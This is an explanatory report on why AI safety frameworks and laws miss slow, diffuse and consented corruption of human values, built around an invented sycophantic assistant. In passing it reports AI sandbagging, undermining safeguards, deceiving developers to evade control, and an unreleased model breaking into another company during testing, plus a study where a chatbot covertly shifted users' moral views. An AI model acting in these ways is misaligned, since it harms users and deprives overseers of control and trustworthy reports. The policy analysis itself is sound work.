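# Why AI risk assessment misses slow, diffuse and consented harms to human values

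## What value corruption is and how a threat model works

Value corruption happens when AI systems change people's values for the worse, by a standard those people had reason to accept. AI safety researchers have discussed it since at least 2018, but AI developers and governments seldom include it among the catastrophic risks they assess. They mostly assess visible disasters, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. The assessor describes how the disaster would happen, works out which abilities an AI system would need, and tests for them. Value corruption fits this procedure badly because it can happen without an attack, an accident, or any complaint from the people affected.

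A change in values is not harmful in itself. People's values shift when they have children, emigrate or read a novel that affects them deeply, and "value change" is the neutral term for any such shift, good or bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, uses rating rules that count a changed moral position as genuine learning if the user thought the chatbot's view over and feels that the new position is authentically their own. This test is rough, and someone thoroughly won over by a persuader might also pass it.

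### Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, described the problem in his 2018 post "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". The post is listed on the *Human-AI Safety* page of the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. He starts from a known weakness of machine learning, which is that a system trained on examples does well on inputs that resemble them but can fail badly on others. Engineers call it distributional shift when the inputs a system receives after training differ from the data it learned from. An adversarial example is an input that someone has searched for because it produces a wrong answer. For instance, changes too small to see can make a classifier label a photograph of a bus as an ostrich.

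Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of this weakness. If they have it, an AI system can do damage while sincerely trying to help. It might give people so much power so quickly, or put them in situations so new, that their moral development cannot keep up. It might invent pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do in a weaker form. An assistant that tries to find out what its user most wants could in effect be searching for adversarial examples, because the user may have no good reason to want the offer that draws the strongest response. A user who asks for moral arguments may get some that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

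The analogy is imperfect because when a classifier mislabels a bus, other people can see the mistake. It is less clear what a person's values could be wrong about, since for many purposes they are themselves the standard. Dai's answer is that a person's values probably make sense only in a small range of possible situations and give more or less random answers outside it, and that those random answers shouldn't count as what the person really values. Unlike classifiers, people can also reason explicitly, notice that their intuition and their argument disagree, and stop. Human persuaders get past this defence fairly often (cults are one of Dai's examples), and he doubts that it would hold against something much better at finding weaknesses. This is conjecture by analogy, and the post offers no experiment. But the conclusion requires only that people sometimes judge badly in unfamiliar conditions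 and that AI will create many such conditions.

### Neighbouring harms

Dai treats manipulation, which requires someone trying to change your values, as a separate problem. It favours the manipulator, who can easily check whether the attempt has worked, while a system built to protect you has to tell manipulation from useful discussion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that, unknown to them, had instructions to argue the rating down if it began above the midpoint and up if it began below. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral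 one, which the researchers take as a sign that they had not noticed the attempt. The sample is small, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again, though the researchers report further analyses that rule this explanation out.

People's values can shift even when nobody is trying to change them and the AI has no instruction to do so. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes an assistant that maximises whatever its users say they want, and so reinforces momentary impulses they would later reject. Its users may drift from the many things they cared about towards a few thin aims that are easy to optimise, a process the paper discusses as value collapse.

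Deskilling removes an ability without changing a person's values. A doctor who lets software read every scan for ten years may lose the ability to read them herself but still care about her patients as much as before. People can also lose political or economic power without wanting anything different. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. It mentions the possibility that AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities until humanity has lost control. Voters might then keep all their convictions but find that these no longer affect any decisions.

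Lock-in is almost the reverse of corruption, because values stay the same when they ought to have changed. Shah and colleagues give the example of everyone relying on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions. If such an assistant had existed in 1950, with the opinions of that time, it might have changed nobody's mind about divorce, even though views on divorce needed to change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, mentions both dangers, that autonomous agents may bias human values in an undesirable direction or reinforce outdated ones. It attributes both to misaligned agents, meaning agents whose aims differ from what people intend. Dai argues that good alignment may not be enough. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) goes further than Dai, arguing that people are more likely to trust a more strongly aligned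 assistant, which is therefore more likely to shape their values.

### Slow, diffuse and consented

Three properties make a harm hard to assess, and each can occur without the other two. A slow harm builds up over months or years rather than happening at one moment. If a family unknowingly drinks from a lead pipe for a decade, the harm is slow, but the damage to each child is large, a doctor can trace it, and the family never agreed to it.

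A diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that no one person's loss is large or traceable. If a thief took one cent from each of 100 million bank accounts in a single night, he would gain a million dollars, and few account holders would mind. The harm would be diffuse even though it was sudden and nobody consented to it.

A consented harm comes from use that the affected person chose and approves of. For example, someone who damages his hearing at one very loud concert has a serious injury with a known date and cause. The harm is consented because he bought the ticket and would go again.

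Value corruption need not be slow, diffuse or consented to. A cult, for example, can corrupt a recruit's values in two weeks. But the kind that assessors are most likely to miss has all three properties. Each makes it hard to detect for a different reason, so a remedy for one may not help with the others. Following people for longer would help assessors detect slow changes, but it would not address the difficulty caused by consent.

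### Threat models

A threat model is a stated causal path from an AI system, through an actor or a malfunction, to a specified severe harm. The practice comes from computer security. Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* lists Ed Amoroso's 1994 work on attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it, among the better-known early attempts at structure. Kohnfelder and Garg's *The threats to our products* (1999) gave Microsoft's product teams six kinds of threat to look for during design: an impostor posing as a user, tampering with data, users who can deny what they did, leaks of private information, loss of service, and an outsider gaining privileges. The initials of their technical names spell STRIDE. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's textbook chapter *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025),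 Microsoft introduced the method to counter early security problems in its products. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, tells designers to consider how an intruder might attack the system, then build in the defences.

Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. Only their definition of an attack requires a malicious intruder. A threat, as they define it, does require a resource, such as a file, whose undamaged state everyone knows. They come closest to this report's subject in a short passage on "trust abuse", where a product from a trusted source violates the user's privacy, perhaps unintentionally. Their example is code that sends a user's profile back to the vendor without the user's confirmation. They list trust abuse among the threats that software cannot completely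 address. By their description, the problem would seem to disappear if the user clicked "yes".

Shah and colleagues apply the practice to AI. The assessor begins with an actor who has a motive, or with a malfunction, and traces a realistic path from there to severe harm. The assessor then identifies which of the model's abilities the path depends on and sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which the model would help the actor significantly more than existing tools do. The next step is to design a test that shows whether a model is near the threshold. Safeguards are applied to any model that reaches it.

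A biological weapon illustrates the chain. The actor is a small group that wants to start an epidemic but lacks the training. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes the worry that a language model might advise groups that could not have developed such a weapon alone. The path runs from obtaining a dangerous agent to releasing it, after which it spreads from person to person. The relevant ability is guiding an amateur through the process. Shah and colleagues suggest a possible threshold, which a model reaches if it can help an amateur build a bioweapon and so "meaningfully" increase the amateur's power to do severe harm. They admit that defining a word like "meaningfully" takes an enormous amount of work.

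Evaluators have to test indirectly, because they can't ethically let an amateur try. They might give the model a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, or measure how much it helps volunteers with a difficult task. They should also try to draw out roughly what a determined attacker could, for instance by training the model further, because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge. Since they can't test constantly, they set a warning level somewhat below the real threshold, to leave time to prepare. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring for suspicious requests, giving only vetted users access to the dangerous abilities, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft. A team of testers then tries to get past these safeguards as an attacker would. Much of this is guesswork, but there is something to write down at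 every step.

### An invented case

This example and its numbers are invented. An AI assistant has 100 million satisfied users. Among other things, they ask it about small obligations, such as a dinner they no longer feel like attending or a favour they agreed to do. The assistant is kind and sensible, and helps them find a graceful way out. Over time, the users come to care a little less about keeping promises that have become inconvenient. The average strength of this value falls by 0.02 standard deviations a month. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another.

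That moves the average user from the 50th percentile of the original population to about the 49th in one month. If the drift continues at this rate and the spread between people stays the same, it adds up to 0.24 standard deviations in a year and 1.2 in five years. Assuming a bell curve, the average user after five years would care about promises as much as someone near the 12th percentile did at the start.

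It is hard to identify a harmful actor here, because the users mean no harm and the developer wanted only to please them. The drift is easier to classify as a malfunction, because Shah and colleagues define misalignment broadly enough to include sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A model can pick up this tendency when human raters reward agreeable answers. If the drift had a similar origin, an assessor could record it as a malfunction. But the assessor would first have to know about the drift, and nothing about this assistant would prompt anyone to look for it.

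One can sketch a path from advice to habit to conviction, but not the severe harm at the end of it, and the rest of the threat model can't be filled in. The assistant needs only the ordinary competence of a pleasant chatbot, and the total effect depends on how many people use it and for how long. So there is no level of skill at which the danger begins, and a capability test has no threshold to measure against. A developer could look for the drift in users' values directly, but to have an 80% chance of detecting one month's worth, by the usual statistical conventions, it would need about 39,000 people with the assistant and as many without it. Teng and colleagues had 53. The standard safeguards don't apply either, because no single request deserves a refusal, and restricting access would mean turning away satisfied customers who have done nothing wrong.

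Shah and colleagues recognise such cases and call them structural risks, meaning harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes stretch over so long a time that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. They leave these risks out of their approach because a single technical solution is unlikely and the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply. This is a reasonable division of labour, but that time helps only if someone is measuring the harm, and nobody is doing so in the invented case.

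The lack of an attacker does not by itself rule out a threat model in a wider sense. Bales uses the term for any systematic assessment of how AI might lead to catastrophe, and he builds one in which several harms from AI interact and make each other worse. He explicitly includes systemic harms, which have no single responsible agent and no single acute event. But nearly everyone already counts the harms he starts from, such as cyberattacks and unemployment, as bad. People could disagree about whether those who have become more relaxed about broken promises have been harmed at all.

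## How capability thresholds decide which risks are tracked

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for deciding which risks to test for and which safeguards a test result triggers. Most of the rules concern risks already on the developer's list. For value corruption, the earlier step of choosing which risks to list matters more, because nobody tests for a risk that isn't listed. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about this step and gives five criteria a risk must meet to be listed.

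OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. For each it sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens an unprecedented one. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic technical training make a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or could carry out the whole process itself if connected to the right equipment.

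Every covered model goes through automated tests before release. A group of senior staff reviews the results, asks for deeper testing if it needs more evidence, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

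Following these rules can delay training and require more computing. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by mid-August OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold, and begun monitoring its most capable models, which took roughly 20% extra computing. A risk outside the tracked categories has no threshold, so it can't trigger measures like these.

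### The five criteria

OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. One test of these criteria is the hypothetical assistant from the previous section, which has 100 million satisfied users. By helping them out of small obligations, it makes them care slightly less each month about keeping promises.

A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal path by which the most advanced AI would lead to severe harm. The first half of the assistant's path is believable, since Teng and colleagues shifted people's moral ratings with brief conversations, although their chatbot had instructions to do so. Nobody has worked out the second half, in which people taking promises less seriously leads to severe harm. One possibility is that people who expect others to break promises ask for deposits, write longer contracts and lend less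 money, which might harm a whole economy. An assessor could accept this as a path, but it is much less detailed than the one for a biological weapon.

The assistant most clearly fails the measurability criterion, which requires that OpenAI be able to build or adopt tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI's testers check whether a model can supply critical information at each of five stages: forming the idea, then obtaining, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. The assistant's effect could in principle be measured, but only across tens of thousands of users, and the criterion concerns only what a model can do. A tester could count how often the assistant helps people get out of their promises, but that would measure a habit of the model, and nobody knows how closely the habit tracks what users come to care about.

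OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose an AI assistant with 100 million users makes people's promises less reliable. Cancelled dinners don't kill anyone, but the economic damage might be large enough to count as severe. If missed appointments and legal fees cost each user and the people around them $2,000 over five years, or about $33 a month, the total would be $200 billion. That figure isn't absurd, although no one could trace the loss to the assistant. But most of what people would object to is living among friends who no longer keep their word, and OpenAI's definition doesn't count that loss.

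An outcome is net new if nobody could bring it about with the tools that existed before advanced AI, and OpenAI suggests 2021 as the baseline. Television, advertising and social media helped change people's values long before then, so changing values is not new in itself. But OpenAI compares outcomes at the same scale, by the same actor and for the same cost. In 2021 nobody could give 100 million people patient, private advice about their own obligations for next to nothing, so an assessor who gives weight to scale and cost could say that the assistant meets the net new criterion.

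The last criterion requires that people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or that the harm is inevitable because it has no feasible remedy. A drift in users' values that takes five years is not instantaneous, so it meets the criterion only if it has no feasible remedy. The developer could change the assistant tomorrow, which suggests that a remedy exists, but it is less certain that the users' old values would return or that anyone would ask for the change.

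A risk has to meet all five criteria to be tracked. Even an assessor who resolved every doubtful point in favour of tracking the assistant would have to leave it out, because no test of its capabilities would measure the danger.

OpenAI calls risks that fall short of its criteria for tracking Research Categories, and says it will develop threat models and tests for them so that it can perhaps track them later. The five categories are acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and copying itself independently, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. All five concern dangerous things that a model might do or help someone do. None covers how ordinary use affects the user, although a poorly understood risk such as value corruption would seem to belong on a list like this.

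### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI once tracked persuasion, a risk closer to slow, diffuse and consented harms. The first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), gave persuasion its own category. A model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. The second version dropped the category and did not keep it even for research.

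OpenAI gave several reasons for excluding persuasion from the framework. It already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates misuse such as influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It believes many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentions its work on technical standards and state laws for showing where AI-made content came from. It also wrote that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not meet it. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), adds that OpenAI would handle persuasion partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by relying on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

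In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects strongly to the exclusion of persuasion. He could find only one technical ground for it, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He partly accepts the logic, and thinks that people being able to deal with a harm after it starts and muddle through is a good reason to leave it out. But he argues that persuasion could be impossible to undo or stop once it had begun, "because you (and others) would be persuaded not to". A sufficiently persuasive model could also convince people that it was not especially persuasive. He thinks the difficulty begins well below the old Critical level.

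OpenAI's wording points at least as much to the definition of severe harm as to the fifth criterion, so answering the fifth criterion would not be enough to restore persuasion as a tracked risk. The objection to the fifth criterion is still a good one, because a remedy requires someone who wants it. The objection also applies to the invented assistant, which is not trying to persuade anybody, because the users whose values have shifted would have to ask for the shift to be reversed.

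The strength of this objection depends on how many people the change has missed. In the invented case, about 12% of users would still care about promises after five years as much as the average person did at the start. There would also be people who never used the assistant, some of whom would complain about their friends. So the change may be harder to remedy than OpenAI's criterion assumes, but it would not be irremediable. The objection is much stronger for the kind of model Mowshowitz has in mind, which can convince nearly everyone.

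Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that other experts were divided over the removal. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people who know little about AI. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said that the risk was hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The same ability can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research by scientists at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

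A restored persuasion category would still not have covered the hypothetical assistant. A persuasion threshold is based on how well a model can change someone's mind when it tries. The assistant isn't trying to change anyone's mind, and it might do badly in a debate.

### Manipulation in later frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. This description does not seem to fit the invented case, because nobody in it has a strategy.

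OpenAI sets no capability tiers for manipulation, though it sets out three, with examples, for each of the other three risks. It also estimates how likely and how severe those three risks are, but not manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the area is so new. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of them as exploratory too. Its other reason is that it thinks many of the risks from manipulation are better addressed by monitoring after release than by testing a model beforehand.

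This seems right for the invented assistant, since its users' values don't begin to drift until they use it. But a lot depends on what the monitors look for. OpenAI mentions threat intelligence, automated detection, human review and investigations. These are good ways to find a user who is running a propaganda campaign. In a conversation about an unwanted dinner, they would show a polite user and a helpful answer. To detect the drift, OpenAI would have to track how its users' values change over time, which is different from watching for misuse.

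Google DeepMind did set a threshold for harmful manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* as a "critical capability level", the company's name for a capability threshold. It applies to a model whose powers of manipulation someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in particular high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably result. The wording partly suits slow change, because the change may happen "over the course of interactions with the model" and so need not occur in a single conversation. The invented assistant might also change behaviour systematically and, after five years, substantially. But nobody is misusing it, and a favour that someone no longer wants to do is not a high-stakes context. In April 2026 the company revised the framework and added lower levels in certain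 domains to spot less extreme risks sooner. A lower level could help an assessor notice a model that is weaker at manipulation, but it would still be a level of ability.

Mowshowitz had complained in 2025 that persuasion was missing from other developers' comparable frameworks, and Google DeepMind added its level about five months after OpenAI removed its own category. Anthropic's latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, is instead organised around a roadmap for safety work and a series of written risk reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. For example, Anthropic has published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Dangers that nobody can reduce to a test fit more easily in a written report than in a table of thresholds. But *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in which Anthropic announced this approach, presents it as a policy for catastrophic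 risks, so someone would first have to persuade Anthropic that value corruption is one.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed its criteria for tracking risks. Mowshowitz, who harshly criticised Meta at the time for requiring that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, says Meta was the first to propose this requirement. So the criterion that is hardest for a slow harm to meet is not unique to OpenAI.

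The criteria may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and that one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated another model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, concentrates on containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. The events behind the rewrite all concern what a model can break into, so there is little reason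 to expect the new version to cover what users come to value.

### Why ability is a poor proxy

Capability thresholds make sense when more capable models are more dangerous. If a model can't explain how to grow a pathogen, it can't help anyone grow one, however many people ask. A model's effect on human values also depends on how many people use it, for how long, and how it behaves by default.

Suppose a very persuasive model can weaken someone's commitment to promises by half a standard deviation in one conversation. The invented assistant weakens it by 0.02 standard deviations in a month, or about 0.0007 per conversation if its users talk to it once a day. A test based on single conversations would rate the persuasive model about 750 times as strong, and a developer might reasonably worry about that model and release the assistant. But after 25 months the assistant has weakened its users'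 commitment just as much, and it has 100 million users. If the persuasive model had reached a million people by then, the assistant would have changed 100 times as many.

This comparison assumes that tiny effects add up and don't fade between conversations. If they fade quickly, the assistant is nearly harmless and the test gave the right answer. A capability test can't show whether the effects add up or fade.

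The way developers run their tests makes the mismatch worse. OpenAI tries to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model, so its evaluators use the highest settings, the best supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. This is sensible if the danger is an adversary. But the assistant's users ask it ordinary questions, and evaluators who push the model to its limits may never see the ordinary answers that matter here.

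Weaker models also get less scrutiny. OpenAI's rules cover every new frontier model and some other systems that might plausibly reach a threshold. A smaller model that OpenAI derives from one below the High threshold usually needs no further safety measures. Goldman and Kahn report that in April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised companies for using the word "frontier" in this way. Checking weaker models less is fairly safe for cyberattacks, because a weaker model can do less damage. But a small, cheap model that a company gives to everyone could easily influence people's values more than a brilliant one that only a few laboratories can afford.

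Ability is relevant because people probably return more often to an assistant that gives good advice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* made a similar point about trust in well-aligned systems. The qualities that make an assistant useful may therefore also increase its influence, but a developer is unlikely to treat usefulness as a warning sign.

OpenAI's framework defines two of its Research Categories, underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, by a model's "ability and propensity", so in principle it can cover what a model tends to do as well as what it is able to do. An evaluator could test propensity in the invented case by giving the assistant a thousand everyday dilemmas and counting how often it suggested a way out of a promise. The developer already knows how many users it has and how often they return. Together with that information, the count would be a better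 starting point than a test of how persuasive the model could be, though the developer still wouldn't know how the advice affected users.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

One alternative is to limit harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which concern how likely and severe the resulting harm would be. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For AI, a risk threshold might cap the number of percentage points a model adds to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

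Koessler and colleagues call a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many malicious people have access to the model, how able and willing they are to use it, and how well society has prepared. They also suggest that "threat model" may not be the best term, since its origins in security may lead people to focus too narrowly on security risks. They prefer "risk model", a map of the paths from risk factors to harm. Such a map doesn't require an attacker, and it could include the number of users and the length of use.

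A risk threshold for the invented assistant might limit the chance that its average user's commitment to promises falls by more than half a standard deviation in five years. To apply it, someone would have to estimate that chance and work out how much of the fall would have happened without the assistant. This is difficult, but the threshold would at least refer to what people are worried about.

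Koessler and colleagues nonetheless advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable. They propose deciding how much risk is acceptable, working out the level of ability at which a model would exceed it, and using that level as the capability threshold. For biological weapons, the calculation could start from an acceptable chance of a given number of deaths. For the assistant, it would fail because no particular level of ability produces the harm. Harms of this kind could therefore influence decisions only through direct use of risk estimates, which Koessler and colleagues allow as one consideration among several and expect to count for more as the estimates improve.

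A risk threshold for value corruption would also need a unit. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds have the advantage of measuring different dangers on one scale, such as expected deaths or dollars, so that a company can divide its safety effort consistently. On either scale, a change in values counts for almost nothing until it kills someone or costs money. A company that replaced all its capability thresholds with risk thresholds might track value corruption no better than before.

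*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defines intolerable risk to include "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", as well as harm to public safety, human rights and the economy. The harm may be an unintended consequence of a chain of events. The researchers, who work on AI policy at the University of California, Berkeley, defined categories only for malicious use of particular capabilities in their first draft, in November 2024. Workshops and new policy proposals then convinced them that the most likely insidious risks would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains, so they broadened the draft. They argue that sorting risks by capability leaves out long-term effects such as the deterioration of democratic norms.

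The definition is wide enough to include value corruption, but none of the eight risk categories that Raman and colleagues select covers a change in values that nobody intends. The closest is persuasion and manipulation. The definition also leaves unclear whether "unwelcome" depends on people's judgment before or after their values change. The assistant's users might have objected at the start to what they were going to become, but five years later most of them would see nothing wrong with it.

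### The case for a narrow scope

OpenAI deliberately sets a high bar for severe harm so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. There are good reasons for this, since each tracked category needs a threat model, tests for every major release, safeguards, and time from the senior people who review the results. If the list also included value corruption, loneliness and the loss of professional skills, the group deciding whether a model can break into a hospital's computers would have to consider those too.

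The events of 2026 support this argument. OpenAI tracked cybersecurity as a risk category with defined thresholds, yet one of its models still broke into another company. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that can be so wrong about a risk it tests for has good reason to get better at assessing that risk before it adds vaguer ones.

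Insisting on measurability is also reasonable, because nobody can check whether a company has kept to a threshold that has no test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analyst's post from April 2025, calls the second version's structure more sensible than the first's. But it argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that they work. If that is true of biological weapons, a threshold for value corruption would probably commit OpenAI to even less.

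The defence also relies on other policies to cover what the frameworks leave out. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an announcement from October 2024, says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones the company monitors, that its Usage Policy forbids such things as spreading misinformation, and that it studies the broader effects of its models on society. OpenAI likewise continues to study how its models persuade people and affect users' emotional well-being. This division of labour is reasonable for deliberate manipulation, because someone who uses a chatbot for a propaganda campaign is breaking a rule and the company can close the account.

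This approach works less well for a drift that nobody intends. A usage policy governs what users do, and the assistant's users have done nothing wrong. Research on society might find the drift if someone looked for it, but a finding would not trigger safeguards the way crossing a capability threshold does.

The Model Spec is more promising because it governs how a model behaves by default, which is where the drift begins. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, one of which is human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, although OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. A model that followed this rule would be less likely to steer people towards goals that weren't theirs. But the invented assistant already helps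 its users do what they want, which is to stay at home. It could follow the rule perfectly, and the developer could confirm this, without anyone learning that the users had begun to care less about their promises.

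## Slow harm and the definition of a catastrophe as a single event

OpenAI could choose its own definition of severe harm, but some lawmakers have now written definitions too. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. They must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, which in effect makes capability thresholds a legal requirement. Developers may cover other risks in the framework, but they don't have to.

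### California's single incident

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

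The invented assistant, which makes its 100 million users care a little less each month about keeping promises, would not meet this definition at any scale. On the rough figures in the previous section, it might cost people $200 billion over five years. That averages about $110 million a day, enough to pass California's $1 billion mark in less than two weeks. But the loss comes from many separate broken promises, and helping someone cancel a dinner isn't one of the three things on the list. Much of the cost would be wasted time and legal fees, which are hard to describe as property damage. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and advice on cancelling a dinner is easy to find.

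Much less debatable harms would not meet the definition either. Suppose a chatbot's advice led 60 people to kill themselves over two years. The number of deaths is above the limit, but each death would be a separate incident, and giving bad advice to a desperate person is not on the list. To cover such a case, California would have to change both the single-incident rule and the list.

New York's legislature left out the single-incident rule when it first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, which New York has since amended, defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. Deaths in separate places could presumably have counted together. The harm still had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The invented assistant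 does nothing that would be a crime for a person, so this definition would have excluded it too.

SB 53 does not define "incident", and an incident can last a long time. People would call a three-month oil well leak one incident, and might say the same of a model that escapes and spends a year stealing money. So a fairly slow harm can still qualify if everybody can identify it as one event. The assistant's effect on its users has a common cause, but it is spread over billions of conversations, which nobody would ordinarily call one incident.

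There are reasons for drafting the law so narrowly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024. The sponsors of SB 53 then dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to reduce opposition. Companies also need to know what they can be fined for, and it is much easier to agree on whether an explosion happened than on whether people have become less considerate. This is a good argument for a narrow legal duty, but a weaker one for treating the definition as a complete account of what could go badly wrong.

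The law does not require lawmakers to review that definition regularly. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

### What incident reports can pick up

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already occurred: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially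 higher catastrophic risk. The Assembly committee notes that amendments limited some of these categories to incidents that result in harm.

A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports, but someone who thought the assistant had made her brother unreliable would have no date to give and no category that fit his case.

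The European Union has a broader system. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily use its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to those with the most advanced models. Signatories report serious harm to a person's health, including mental health, within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. A reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough. The report can give approximate dates, and it can describe an affected group if there is no individual victim.

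These rules could cover a user who became severely depressed over eight months of conversations with a chatbot. The 15 days begin when the developer finds out, so it wouldn't matter that the harm had been slow. The developer would also have to describe the chain of events and analyse which of the model's outputs had led to the harm. This seems feasible for one depressed user, because an investigator could read their conversations. It seems harder in the assistant's case, because no particular answer changed anybody.

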